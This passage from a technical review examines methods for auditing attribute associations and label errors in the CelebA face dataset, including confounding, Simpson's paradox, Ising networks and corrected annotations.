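The arrows in the graph need similar care. Huang and colleagues describe s(j,i) as the degree to which j predicts i. Consider a link between "Male" and a kind of beard such as "Goatee". An arrow from "Goatee" to "Male" would require goatees on more than four-fifths of the gender classifier's easiest images, which is practically impossible because blond hair and heavy makeup are the most overrepresented attributes in those images. Any arrow must therefore run from "Male" to "Goatee", which by their description would mean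 that being male predicts having a goatee. But the calculation measures the share of men among the goatee classifier's easiest images. If those images show goatees, a high share of men is evidence of the reverse, that having a goatee predicts being male. The direction matters a great deal for beards in general, because most men in CelebA are clean-shaven.

The masks also complicate the ranking, because the smallest possible mask is an empty one, which replaces the whole face with a plain colour. An empty mask is enough whenever the classifier's output for the face matches its output for a plain-colour image. For a rare attribute such as baldness, the classifier may well output "not bald" for a plain-colour image, so the easiest images could be ordinary faces with a full head of hair. Running the 40 classifiers on plain-colour images would show how much this matters.

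### The range of the score

Huang and colleagues describe the score as running from −1 to 1, but for most attributes it cannot reach both ends. The lowest possible value of P_ij is 0, when no easy image has attribute j. If P_j is below one half, the denominator is 1 − P_j, so the lowest possible score is −P_j / (1 − P_j). This reaches −0.8, the threshold for a negative link in the graph, only when P_j is at least 0.8 / 1.8, or 44.4%. A rarer attribute cannot produce a negative link, even if no easy image has it.

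The same limit applies to positive scores for common attributes. P_ij cannot exceed 1, so if P_j is above one half, the score cannot exceed (1 − P_j) / P_j. An attribute with a base rate above 55.6% cannot reach a score of 0.8.

| Attribute j | Base rate | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Hair | 4.2% | −0.04 | 1 |
| Brown Hair | 20.3% | −0.25 | 1 |
| Black Hair | 23.9% | −0.31 | 1 |
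| Heavy Makeup | 38.4% | −0.62 | 1 |
| Male | 41.9% | −0.72 | 1 |
| Smiling | 48.0% | −0.92 | 1 |
| Young | 77.9% | −1 | 0.28 |
| No Beard | 83.4% | −1 | 0.20 |

"No Beard" is the extreme case. Even if all 814 of the easiest images for gender showed beardless women, "No Beard" would score only (1 − 0.834) / 0.834, or 0.20. This helps to explain why beards are missing from the top predictors of gender, although they are among the best evidence of gender in the whole dataset. If the easiest images all show women, beards can affect the ranking only through this small positive score for "No Beard".

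Of CelebA's 40 attributes, 33 can produce a strong link only by being overrepresented, and two ("Young" and "No Beard") only by being underrepresented. The other five, such as "Smiling" and "Attractive", can do either. "Male" is one of the 33. If the easiest images for a beard classifier all show men, the link from "Male" scores 1 and enters the graph. If the easiest images for a makeup classifier all show women, the link from "Male" scores −0.72 and stays out. The graph can therefore show a link from gender to beards but not one from gender to makeup, even if both subsets are completely one-sided. Renaming the attribute "Female" would not help, because it only reverses the sign. (That is otherwise a point in the score's favour, since the size of nPMI does change with the wording of a label.)

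The threshold also favours attributes that most of the easy images have over those that are much more common there than usual but still in the minority. An attribute with a base rate below one half can score above 0.8 only if more than 80% of the easy images have it. If grey hair, with a base rate of 4.2%, appeared in 42% of the easy images, it would be ten times as common as usual but would score 0.39 and not appear in the graph.

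It may be better to keep the original formula and print each score next to the lowest and highest values it could have taken. Dividing each fall by P_j and each rise by 1 − P_j would let every attribute reach both −1 and 1, but baldness, goatees, moustaches and sideburns would then all score close to −1 in a subset of women, and the negative end of the ranking would be filled with attributes that few people have. The original denominator keeps their scores near zero.

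### What the classifier adds to the label counts

Huang and colleagues did not compare their ranking with one made from the labels, so it is unclear whether using the 6.5 million masks gave a better result. We can make a rough comparison for gender. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) lists the base rates of 26 CelebA attributes and how the images with each attribute divide between men and women. From these figures and the ones already given for makeup and lipstick, we can calculate what s(j, Male) would be if the easy subset were a random sample of women.

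A sample of that kind would already change how often most attributes appear. According to *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), 21 of the 39 attributes other than gender occur more often with women and 18 more often with men.

| Attribute j | Share of all images | Share of women | Score for a random sample of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 47.0% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Heavy Makeup | 38.4% | 66% | 0.45 |
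| Arched Eyebrows | 26.6% | 42% | 0.21 |
| Wearing Earrings | 18.7% | 31% | 0.15 |
| Blond Hair | 14.9% | 24% | 0.11 |
| Brown Hair | 20.3% | 24% | 0.05 |
| Black Hair | 23.9% | 20% | −0.05 |

Heavy makeup would rank high from the gender labels alone. Blond hair would come behind lipstick, makeup, arched eyebrows and earrings, yet Huang and colleagues found it in the top two. Brown hair is about as common among women as blond hair and would have a slightly positive score from the labels, but their score for it was negative. The masks therefore show that the classifier needs less of the picture for blond women than for other women, which the gender labels alone could not show. A gender classifier that relies on hair colour would produce this pattern, because 94% of blond people in CelebA are women, compared with 69% of brown-haired people. But the pattern could also arise if blond women appear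 more often in posed studio portraits.

A better version of the audit would select the easiest images of women and of men separately, then compare each group with all training images of the same gender instead of with the full training set. Blond hair would then count only to the extent that it is more common in the easiest images of women than in images of women generally, and beards would be assessed the same way among men.

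Huang and colleagues say that their result matches a well-known bias in CelebA. It involves the same two attributes, gender and blond hair, but the usual test measures the reverse, whether a blond-hair classifier relies on gender. Ramaswamy and colleagues have some evidence on which direction is more likely. They trained classifiers on images in which two attributes were either both present or both absent, so a classifier could use either one, and then used balanced images to test which it had learned. They repeated this with images that had exactly one of the two attributes. Gender was easier to learn than 18 of the 20 attributes they tried, including all the hair colours, and only glasses and hats were easier than gender. So a network that could use either gender or blond hair tends to learn gender. A gender classifier may still use hair colour as one clue among several, especially when,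 as in Huang and colleagues' model, the same features are also used to recognise hair colour.

### How far the results have been tested

Huang and colleagues could count how many tampered images their method caught because they had done the tampering themselves. They had no list of true biases for the faces, so their only evidence was that the links they found resembled stereotypes and earlier findings. They also did not test whether any of the links harms accuracy, for example whether the gender classifier makes more mistakes on women without makeup or blond hair.

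Some checks would have been easy to add. The appendix shows masks that fall on the expected part of the face for each attribute, but the score uses only a mask's size and ignores its position. If the gender classifier relies on blond hair, its masks for blond women should cover the hair. Varying the 0.5% cut-off would also help. Every score shrinks to zero as the subset grows to include the whole training set, so a threshold of 0.8 is meaningful only for a given cut-off. Each celebrity has about 20 images, so in the worst case an easy subset of 814 images could contain only about 40 people.

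No later study appears to have repeated the face experiment. The closest test of its main assumption, that easy images are the ones where a shortcut works, is *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It used ten datasets with known correlations and five measures of difficulty, none based on masks. One measure was the distance between a classifier's predicted probabilities and the correct label, which, unlike mask size, counts a wrong answer as difficult. On this measure, the easiest images followed the known correlation more often than the hardest ones. The measures that used only distances between image features did little better than chance on several of the more realistic datasets.

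Dharmasiri and colleagues then trained new classifiers on 40% of each dataset and recorded worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of attribute values. In one dataset, Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Training on its easiest images gave a worst-group accuracy of 30.2%, compared with 58.2% for random images and 74.6% for the hardest. This would be expected if easy images teach a model to judge birds by their background. For blond hair and gender in CelebA, the order was reversed, with 79.0% for the easiest images, 58.9% for random ones and 38.3% for the hardest.

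The CelebA result is not very stable. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 60% of the images instead of 40%, a model trained on the easiest images did slightly worse than one trained on random images (71.7% against 73.3%). Labelling mistakes may explain the reversal, since difficulty measures of this kind tend to give wrongly labelled images high scores, and a model trained on the "hardest" CelebA faces may be learning from many wrong labels. A 40% subset is also very different from a 0.5% subset. Still, on the dataset that Huang and colleagues used, training on easy images did not reliably reduce performance on the worst-served group, so an attribute's overrepresentation among easy images is weak evidence that it does harm.

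## Pairs explained by a third attribute

Two attributes can be strongly associated just because both are common among the same people. In CelebA's training images, heavy makeup and "No Beard" have an MCC of 0.35. But nearly everyone with heavy makeup is a woman, and at least 99.8% of women in the dataset have no beard, so once gender is known, makeup adds practically nothing to predicting "No Beard". Gender is a confounder, a third property that produces an association between two others. *SwordBench* instead uses "confounder" for whichever attribute most often accompanies another.

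An auditor can check for a confounder by conditioning on it, which means dividing the images by their value for the third attribute and computing the association score within each group. If the score falls to zero in every group, the third attribute is enough to explain the association. If some association remains, something else contributes too.

### Heavy makeup and arched eyebrows

Makeup and arched eyebrows, one of the pairs in Huang and colleagues' graph, are a less obvious case, in which the third attribute is "Male". Zhang and colleagues report a base rate of 26.6% for arched eyebrows, but 42% of women have them. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* reports that 92% of faces with arched eyebrows are women's, so about 5% of men have them. It reports a rounded figure of 100% for faces with heavy makeup. Park and He report a correlation of −0.667 between heavy makeup and "Male",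 which implies that about 99.7% of faces with heavy makeup are women's.

If makeup and eyebrow shape were unrelated among women, 42% of women with heavy makeup would have arched eyebrows, the same as women in general. Since almost all the faces with heavy makeup are women's, P(arched|makeup) would also be about 0.42, above the base rate of 0.27. About 26,400 training images would have both attributes, compared with the 16,600 expected by chance, and the MCC would be 0.28. That is higher than the MCC of 0.18 between baldness and "Male", even though makeup would be unrelated to eyebrow shape among women.

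The actual association could be stronger or weaker than this, because the published shares do not determine how many images have both labels. The table shows what different values of P(arched\|makeup) would imply if everyone with heavy makeup is a woman.

| P(arched\|makeup) | Share of women without heavy makeup who have arched eyebrows | MCC, all images | MCC, women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 42% | 0.28 | 0 |
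| 0.45 | 37% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 27% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 | 17% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 7% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Anyone with CelebA's label file can find the right row by counting the images with both labels. The link Huang and colleagues report between the two attributes does not show which row is right, because their score covers only the images that are easiest for a classifier.

### Partial correlation

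Multiplying MCCs is a quick way to check many third attributes. If a and b are unrelated within both groups of a yes/no attribute c, the MCC of a and b equals the MCC of a and c multiplied by the MCC of b and c. Being female has an MCC of 0.67 with heavy makeup and 0.41 with arched eyebrows, and the product is the 0.28 found above. For makeup and "No Beard", the product is 0.67 × 0.52, or 0.35, which matches the actual MCC.

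Partial correlation subtracts this product from the observed correlation and rescales the result:

r(a,b given c) = [r(a,b) − r(a,c) r(b,c)] / √[(1 − r(a,c)²)(1 − r(b,c)²)]

Heavy makeup and lipstick have the highest positive correlation in Park and He's matrix, at 0.802. Their correlations with "Male" are −0.667 and −0.789, so gender alone would produce a correlation of 0.53. The partial correlation controlling for gender is 0.60, so much of the association remains. These figures imply that about 98% of people with heavy makeup wear lipstick, compared with about 80% of women overall.

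A partial correlation controlling for gender can be near zero even when the two attributes are associated within each gender, because a positive association among women can cancel out a negative one among men. Computing the score separately for each group avoids this, provided each group has enough images.

### When an association vanishes or reverses

The following invented tables show how conditioning can change the result. Each dataset contains 100 photographs of people with hats and 100 of people without, and each cell gives the number wearing sunglasses.

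| Invented dataset A | Hat | No hat |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Indoors | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

| Invented dataset B | Hat | No hat |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 28 of 80 (35%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Indoors | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 29 of 100 (29%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |

In both datasets, people with hats are more likely to wear sunglasses overall. In dataset A, the association vanishes once we separate outdoor from indoor photographs. In dataset B, it reverses, and people with hats are less likely to wear sunglasses both indoors and outdoors. The overall association is still positive because most of the photographs with hats were taken outdoors, where sunglasses are more common. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

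CelebA seems to contain something similar. Park and He report weak positive correlations between neckties and the facial hair labels, from 0.060 to 0.103. If that range includes "5 o'Clock Shadow", then between 18% and 23% of people with neckties have stubble, compared with 11% of all faces. But almost everyone with a necktie is a man, and 27% of men have stubble. So men with neckties have stubble less often than men in general, perhaps because people shave for formal occasions. (There is no trend to compare among women, since only about 20 images of women have the stubble label.)

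Both figures are correct. Faces with a necktie are more likely than average to have stubble, but men with a necktie are less likely to have it than men in general. A pairwise ranking includes only the overall figure, which a reader could easily mistake for a statement about how men with neckties look.

### Associations created by selection

Conditioning can also create an association. Suppose neckties and smiles are unrelated in a picture agency's 400 portraits. If an editor keeps every portrait with a necktie or a smile but only a tenth of the rest, the two attributes become associated among the portraits kept.

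| Invented archive | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Necktie and smile | 100 | 100 |
| Necktie only | 100 | 100 |
| Smile only | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 10 |

After selection, 50% of people with neckties are smiling, compared with 91% of people without them. The MCC went from 0 to −0.41, although nothing about the people changed. Both attributes affected whether a portrait was kept, so they appear related among the kept portraits.

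A dataset of celebrities is a selected sample of the population. A content analysis of films, cited by Park and He, found that major female characters are mostly in their twenties and thirties, while major male characters are concentrated in their thirties and forties and remain on screen later in life. In photographs of film stars, being female would then correlate with being young even if the two were unrelated in the population. An auditor can't correct for this by conditioning, because the dataset doesn't include people who never became celebrities.

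The same problem can arise when an auditor conditions on a label that depends on other attributes. "Attractive" is the clearest example in CelebA. If annotators gave this label to faces for either youth or makeup, the faces that have it but show no makeup would be more likely to be young than those with makeup. Makeup and youth could therefore look less related among these faces, or even negatively related.

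Perceived gender may have this problem too. CelebA's annotators judged gender from the picture, so makeup and eyebrow shape may have influenced the label. If some faces with neither heavy makeup nor arched eyebrows were labelled "Male" for that reason, the remaining women would be more likely to have at least one of the two, which would make the association between them look too weak. The effect is probably small, since most of these faces would presumably get the same gender label with or without makeup. Still, conditioning on "Male" is not quite the same as conditioning on a fact about the person that predates the photograph.

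### Conditioning on all the other attributes

Gender is only one of 38 attributes that could explain a link between makeup and eyebrows. Dividing the images by all 38 at once would produce about 275 billion groups, nearly all of them empty, so an auditor needs a statistical model instead. One option is to invert the correlation matrix, which gives a partial correlation for every pair, adjusted for all the other attributes. This method assumes that the effects of those attributes add together.

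An Ising network is designed for yes/no variables. Physicists developed the model to describe magnets, in which each atom's orientation depends on its neighbours'. Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019), in *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets*, fitted one to the labels of CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 higher-quality images from CelebA. They ran a logistic regression for each attribute, predicting it from the other 39:

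ln(odds of attribute j) = τ_j + Σ β_jk a_k

Here a_k is 1 if the image has attribute k and 0 if it does not. The weight β_jk is the change in the log-odds of attribute j when attribute k is present and the other 38 attributes stay the same. A weight of 1.1 roughly triples the odds.

The regressions penalise the total size of the weights, which reduces many of them to exactly zero. Each pair has two weights, one from each attribute's regression. The pair gets an edge in the network only if both are nonzero, and the edge's weight is their average.

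A stronger penalty leaves fewer edges. Prabhu and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that still kept the whole network connected. From their formula, each additional neighbour had to improve the fit by about 57 on the chi-squared scale, compared with 3.84 for significance at the usual 5% level. With 30,000 images, a correlation of only about 0.04 meets that threshold. Requiring a connected network also guaranteed every attribute at least one edge, which suited their purpose of correcting an image generator but is not a sensible rule for an audit.

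The constant τ_j is the log-odds of attribute j in a face that has none of the other 39 attributes, not its base rate. It is positive for "Male", even though men are a minority in CelebA, probably because a face without the "No Beard" label has a beard. The attributes with the most negative constants, such as "Rosy Cheeks", are the least likely to be present when the others are absent, although Prabhu and colleagues write that they are the most likely to be present.

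An edge means that two attributes still help to predict each other when the other 38 are known. It has no direction and does not mean that one attribute causes the other. The cause may be something unlabelled, such as the lighting or the occasion. Serianni and colleagues found signs of unlabelled confounders in models' attention maps. Annotators can also produce an edge if their idea of an "arched" eyebrow depends on makeup. This is possible, since two annotators tested by Wu and colleagues reached 95% consistency on only 12 of 40 attributes. Including "Attractive" and "Male" in the regressions can also create associations, in the same way as the editor's selection of portraits.

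A missing edge is also hard to interpret, because conditioning on all the other attributes can remove an association that an auditor wants to find. For example, makeup and lipstick carry much of the same information, so a penalised regression for arched eyebrows might keep lipstick and drop makeup. The network would then have no edge between makeup and eyebrows, even if the same styling session produced both.

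Prabhu and colleagues used their network to study Glow, a model that generates and edits faces. When they made photographs of Barack Obama and Leonardo DiCaprio more "attractive", the results resembled white blonde women. Glow represents each image as a list of numbers, and the editing direction for an attribute is the average list for images with the attribute minus the average for images without it. Pairs of attributes with higher edge weights had more similar editing directions, with a correlation of −0.74 between weight and distance. Prabhu and colleagues took this as evidence that co-occurrence had shaped the model's representation. But two labels that mark mostly the same images will have similar averages in any model, so part of the result follows from how the directions are calculated. Their correction, which subtracts a little of each neighbouring attribute's direction, produced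 more faithful edits in the examples they show, but they did not measure the improvement.

### Combinations that pairs miss

An Ising network still describes attributes two at a time. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) studies associations that appear only in combinations. Its main example comes from imSitu, a dataset of photographs labelled with activities and places. "Unloading" and "indoors" are each more common with men, but people unloading things indoors are more often women. The men tend to be unloading packages outdoors, while the women are unloading laundry or dishes indoors. A ranking of pairs would list both attributes as associated with men and miss the combination.

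A combination of attributes can be skewed even if each attribute is balanced. Suppose that 100 images have attribute a, and 50 of them show women. Half of the 100 also have attribute b, and 40 of those 50 show women, compared with 10 of the 50 without b. Attribute a is balanced overall, but the combination of a and b is 80% female. If b is also balanced overall, scores that pair gender with a or b alone will not reveal the skew.

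Zhao and colleagues built a dataset like this from images of handwritten digits. They divided the digits into two arbitrary groups and turned some of the corner pixels white, so that each white corner was equally common in both groups but certain combinations were not. Of the training images with one combination of two white corners, 80% belonged to the first group. In the predictions of a network trained on the dataset, this share rose to 92%, and the share for another combination rose from 80% to 99%. Measures based on single attributes showed no change.

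They then tested three real datasets, repeating images during training so that each single attribute was about equally common in every group. They measured amplification, the average change, in percentage points, in a group's share from the training labels to the model's predictions on test images. The table shows the results when increases and decreases both count as positive.

| Dataset | Groups | Single attributes | All combinations |
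|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | Women and men | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| imSitu | Women and men | 1.3 | 9.4 |
| CelebA | Black, blond and brown hair | 27.4 | 23.1 |

The figures for COCO and imSitu support the claim that balancing single attributes leaves larger biases in combinations, but those for CelebA do not. Zhao and colleagues call the contribution of single attributes in CelebA negligible, because leaving them out changes the average only from 23.1 to 23.2. But combinations greatly outnumber single attributes, so leaving out the single ones could hardly change the average, and their own average is higher.

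Noise probably also inflates the results for combinations. The measure includes combinations that occur only once with a group in the training and test sets. If the model predicts a combination for four images, changing the predicted group of one of them shifts the share by 25 percentage points. Since the measure ignores the direction of each change, such errors add up instead of cancelling. Requiring a minimum number of images per combination would show how much of the difference is real.

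Searching every combination is also impractical. CelebA's 40 attributes form 9,880 groups of three and 91,390 groups of four. At five minutes each, a person would need more than 800 hours to inspect the groups of three alone. Park and He reduced the problem to seven clusters of attributes. They assigned each image to the cluster that had the largest share of its attributes present in the image, then compared how often women and men in each cluster had the "Attractive" label.

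Some associations had opposite signs for women and men. In the largest cluster, which includes makeup, lipstick, smiling and youth, 75% of women and 28% of men were labelled "Attractive". In the cluster for brown hair and bangs, the share was lower for women (60%) but higher for men (40%). A single score for bangs and attractiveness would combine these two patterns.

Assigning images by the share of a cluster's attributes they have makes the clusters harder to interpret. "Wearing Hat" is a cluster of its own, so any face with a hat has 100% of its attributes, while a face would need all 16 attributes of the largest cluster to reach 100% there. A smiling young woman with heavy makeup and a hat is therefore usually assigned to the "Wearing Hat" cluster.

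The cluster that combines facial hair, grey hair, baldness and neckties also contained very few women. It originally included the label "Male", so Park and He repeated the clustering without that label. Still, only 255 of the 21,030 images in the corresponding cluster showed women. These women may also have a different mix of the cluster's attributes than the men, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of gender.

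## How label errors distort the ranking

Dividing faces by gender, or by any other third attribute, works only if the labels are right. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least one third of CelebA's images have one or more incorrect labels. The effect on a ranking depends on how many errors there are and where they fall. Random errors make an association look weaker than it is, while errors concentrated in one group can make it look stronger or create a false one.

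### Three checks of CelebA's labels

Wu and colleagues first had two annotators independently label 1,000 random images for all 40 attributes. They then compared CelebA's labels within 5,068 pairs of duplicate images, in which the same face appears twice with different brightness or editing. Finally, they audited the 12 attributes on which the two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute, two people checked at least 500 images that CelebA labelled as having the attribute and at least 500 labelled as lacking it, and agreed on the correct label for each image.

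| Attribute | Disagreements in 1,000 images | Inconsistency in duplicates | Wrong "yes" labels | Wrong "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched Eyebrows | 406 | 0.191 | not audited | not audited |
| Heavy Makeup | 181 | 0.103 | not audited | not audited |
| No Beard | 34 | 0.077 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Goatee | 16 | 0.130 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 0.070 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Male | 23 | 0.005 | 4.2% | 0.2% |

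An inconsistency of 0 means that duplicates always have the same label, and 1 means that they match no more often than random labels would. (The paper's abstract gives the two error rates for "Mouth Slightly Open" the wrong way round.)

The two annotators agreed on arched eyebrows about as often as they would have by chance. They disagreed on 406 images, compared with about 390 if each had ticked the attribute at random for 26.6% of faces, its base rate in CelebA.

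Wu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the high error rates in the audit, but stress that these are speculative. Short facial hair is ambiguous, which affects the beard and goatee labels. Terms such as "bald", "gray hair" and "mouth slightly open" have no agreed definition. The original annotators may also have seen whole photographs, whereas the audit used cropped faces. A label for a necklace below the crop counts as an error in the audit but is correct for an auditor working with the full images. This may be why 55.8% of the "Wearing Necklace" labels failed the audit.

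Another check gave quite different results for facial hair. In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) asked three people to judge 50 images with each attribute and 50 without. The judges rejected only 3 of the 50 goatees (6%) and 9 of the 50 beards (18%). A single error rate for CelebA's beards would be misleading, because the rate depends on how much hair the checker requires.

The duplicates also suggest that most of the errors the audit found come from differing definitions rather than carelessness. If annotators had made these errors independently on each image, the inconsistency would be about 0.50 for "No Beard" instead of 0.077, and about 0.38 for "Mouth Slightly Open" instead of 0.070. The original annotators probably used a broader definition of a beard, and a narrower definition of an open mouth, than the people who checked their work.

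### Random errors weaken an association

Two numbers describe the errors in a label. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of faces with attribute a that have the label, and specificity (Sp) is the share of faces without the attribute that lack the label. Suppose both are the same whether or not a face has attribute b. Writing a* for the label and a for the true attribute, we get:

P(a*|b) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) P(a|b)

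The same relation holds across all images, with P(a*) and P(a) in place of the conditional probabilities. Subtracting the two equations and multiplying by P(b) gives:

P(a*,b) − P(a*)P(b) = (Se + Sp − 1) × [P(a,b) − P(a)P(b)]

The expression in brackets is the covariance, which is also the numerator of MCC, so random errors multiply that numerator by Se + Sp − 1. If the labels for b also have independent errors, those shrink it again by the corresponding factor. Any number of such random errors will not create a correlation between the labels of two unrelated attributes.

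Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 photographs, 4,000 people wear coats, 1,000 wear scarves, and 900 wear both. Annotators notice 80% of the scarves and wrongly tick "scarf" for 5% of the people without one. The factor is then 0.80 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.75.

| | True attributes | Labels with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with a scarf | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Faces with a scarf and a coat | 900 | 875 |
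| P(coat\|scarf) | 90% | 70% |
| Lift | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| nPMI | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| MCC | 0.34 | 0.23 |

An accurately labelled pair with an MCC of 0.30 would now rank above scarves and coats, although its true association is weaker. Much of this distortion comes from the 5% error rate for people without scarves. There are so many of them that 450 of the 1,250 "scarf" labels are wrong.

In CelebA, random label errors lower the MCC of some attribute pairs much more than others. An attribute's inconsistency score is one minus the MCC between its labels on duplicate images. If the inconsistencies come from independent errors, a pair's measured MCC is its true MCC multiplied by √(1 − inconsistency) for each of the two attributes. "Male" and "Eyeglasses", with scores of 0.005 and 0.022, would keep 99% of their true MCC, while "Pointy Nose" and "Oval Face", with scores of 0.425 and 0.290, would keep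 only 64%. A ranking of CelebA's pairs is therefore tilted towards clearly visible attributes, especially gender.

The measured correlation between heavy makeup and arched eyebrows would be about 85% of its true value. If half of the faces with heavy makeup have arched eyebrows, as in one of the cases considered earlier, the MCC in the labels is 0.42 and the true value would be about 0.49. This correction covers only errors that differ between duplicates, and it would be wrong if the annotators' errors depended on makeup or gender.

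### Errors in the beard labels strengthen the link with gender

The beard labels show how misleading it can be to assume that label errors are random. The training set has 26,991 faces labelled as bearded. If 39.2% of these labels and 1.2% of the "No Beard" labels are wrong, about 18,000 faces actually have beards, which is 11.1% of the images rather than the 16.6% given by the labels.

Almost all the wrong beard labels are on men's faces, because at most about 140 of the faces labelled as bearded are women's. About one in five men without a beard therefore has a beard label, compared with at most one in 650 women. The likely reason is stubble, which many men and few women have. An annotator who counts stubble as a beard will produce this pattern without paying attention to gender.

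Correcting the labels would lower the MCC between beards and "Male" from 0.52 to about 0.42, assuming that the missed beards are also on men. With the error rate that Terhörst and colleagues found, it would be about 0.47. If the same number of errors had been spread randomly over men and women, the MCC from the labels would have been only 0.29. The actual errors raise this pair in the ranking, whereas random errors would have lowered it. Correcting the labels hardly changes the lift, since nearly all bearded faces are men's under either definition, but it lowers the share of men with a beard from 39% to 26%.

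The association remains after the correction, but "visible facial hair" would be a more accurate name for the attribute. An auditor who takes the dataset's name for it literally will overestimate how many men have beards.

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) compared the original labels for open mouths with a version corrected by Wu and colleagues and found that these errors also correlate with other attributes, namely "Smiling", "Blurry" and "High Cheekbones". If annotators missed open mouths mainly on people who were not smiling, for instance, the labels would exaggerate the link between smiling and an open mouth.

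### Do annotators see arched eyebrows more readily on women?

The "Arched Eyebrows" labels may be affected by label leakage, in which an annotator's impression of one attribute affects the label for another. An annotator may tick "Arched Eyebrows" for a woman but not for a man with the same eyebrow shape. The labels would then show a correlation with gender that is not in the faces.

There is good evidence of such leakage in other datasets. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested whether annotators label women and men as "happy" equally often when their facial muscles make the same movements. They used software to detect two movements that define a happy expression, raised cheeks and raised corners of the mouth. They first checked the software against 24,600 expert-labelled images and found it almost equally accurate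 for both genders. They then found significant gender differences in the labels of many datasets of pictures collected from the web, especially for "happy" and "angry".

For CelebA, the evidence is weaker. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through sets of examples and judged that six attributes depended on perceived gender, including "Arched Eyebrows", "Bushy Eyebrows", "Attractive" and "Young". Their illustration shows men labelled "Young" who look older than women without that label, but they did not measure how often this happens. They also excluded attributes that almost no man or almost no woman has, so they did not assess "Heavy Makeup" or "No Beard". Leakage from gender to "Arched Eyebrows" is therefore a hypothesis supported by visual inspection, while leakage to "Heavy Makeup" is a hypothesis without that support.

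The existing checks cannot rule out the extreme case in which label errors create the whole association. In the labels, 42% of women and about 5% of men have arched eyebrows. Suppose that 42% of men actually have them too, and that annotators overlook most of these. The labels would show an MCC of 0.41 between arched eyebrows and being female, although the faces would have no such association. About 21% of the faces without the label would be wrongly labelled. Terhörst and colleagues found 7 such errors in 50 images, or 14%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 27%, which includes 21%. The people who checked the images could also see the whole face, so they may have overlooked arched eyebrows on men too.

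For a better test, the auditor could show annotators only a strip containing the eyebrows, or measure eyebrow curvature with software, and then compare how often men and women with similar eyebrows have the label. As in Chen and Joo's study, the auditor would first have to check that the software is equally accurate for both genders.

The answer matters for the link between heavy makeup and arched eyebrows. Gender alone would produce an MCC of about 0.28 between them, and in the extreme case all of that correlation would come from the annotators. Looking only at women removes the effect of gender, but makeup itself could still influence how annotators judge eyebrows. However, an auditor should not treat every effect of makeup as an error, because people use it to reshape their eyebrows.

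### What the "Male" label can record

"Male" is the most consistent label in the dataset, with contradictory values on only 12 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs. This shows that the annotators judged perceived gender consistently for the same face, but not that they knew the person's gender.

A yes/no label has no option for non-binary people or for "cannot tell". Annotators who were unsure had to choose yes or no, and the dataset does not mark these cases. Park and He warn that such categories can reinforce the assumption that a person's identity is visible in their face.

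The association between beards and "Male" may also be partly circular, because annotators probably used beards, like makeup, as a cue when judging gender. The nearly empty cells for bearded women and men with heavy makeup may reflect how annotators judged gender as well as who is in the dataset. A more accurate version of the same appearance-based label would not show how much each factor contributes.

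Making the labels agree for each person would not reliably fix label errors. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (Liu and Guo, 2018) found that CelebA's labels vary between photographs of the same person and proposed applying a classifier's most confident prediction to all of that person's photographs. This could correct an accidental error in someone's gender label, but it would also erase a real change in how a person presents themselves. It makes little sense for beards or makeup, which can differ from one photograph to the next.

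### Corrected labels and missing values

The most thorough correction so far covers one attribute, "Mouth Slightly Open". Wu and colleagues wrote a detailed definition, labelled part of the dataset by hand, and trained several classifiers on those labels. They accepted the predictions where the classifiers agreed and a manual check found few errors. They sent doubtful images to a person or another round. In all, they labelled 60,858 images by hand, 30% of the dataset.

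The share of mouths labelled open rose from 48.3% to 63.4%. At least 29% of the original "no" labels must have changed, more than the 20.9% in their earlier audit. The new definition may explain some of the difference, since it counts a mouth as open when a straw or cigarette separates part of the lips.

They then trained four networks on the original or the corrected labels. The results for one of them, MOON, are typical:

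| Training labels | Test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 94.1% |
| Original | Corrected | 85.9% |
| Corrected | Original | 85.4% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 95.5% |

The network trained on the original labels reproduced them well, including many of their errors, so high accuracy on CelebA's own test set is no evidence that the labels are right. Adriaensen and colleagues also report that the corrected labels gave a 10.18% gain in the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted open mouths that are correct with the share of actual open mouths that the network found. They recovered part of this gain with the original labels by building estimates of the annotators' error rates into the training. Allowing for errors related to smiling, blur and cheekbones together worked much better than allowing for any one of them.

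Wu and colleagues have published their corrected labels, but similar corrections do not appear to exist for beards, makeup or eyebrows. *DiffInf* (2026) finds and repairs training examples whose labels contradict the image, but it is meant for training better classifiers, not for measuring associations between labels.

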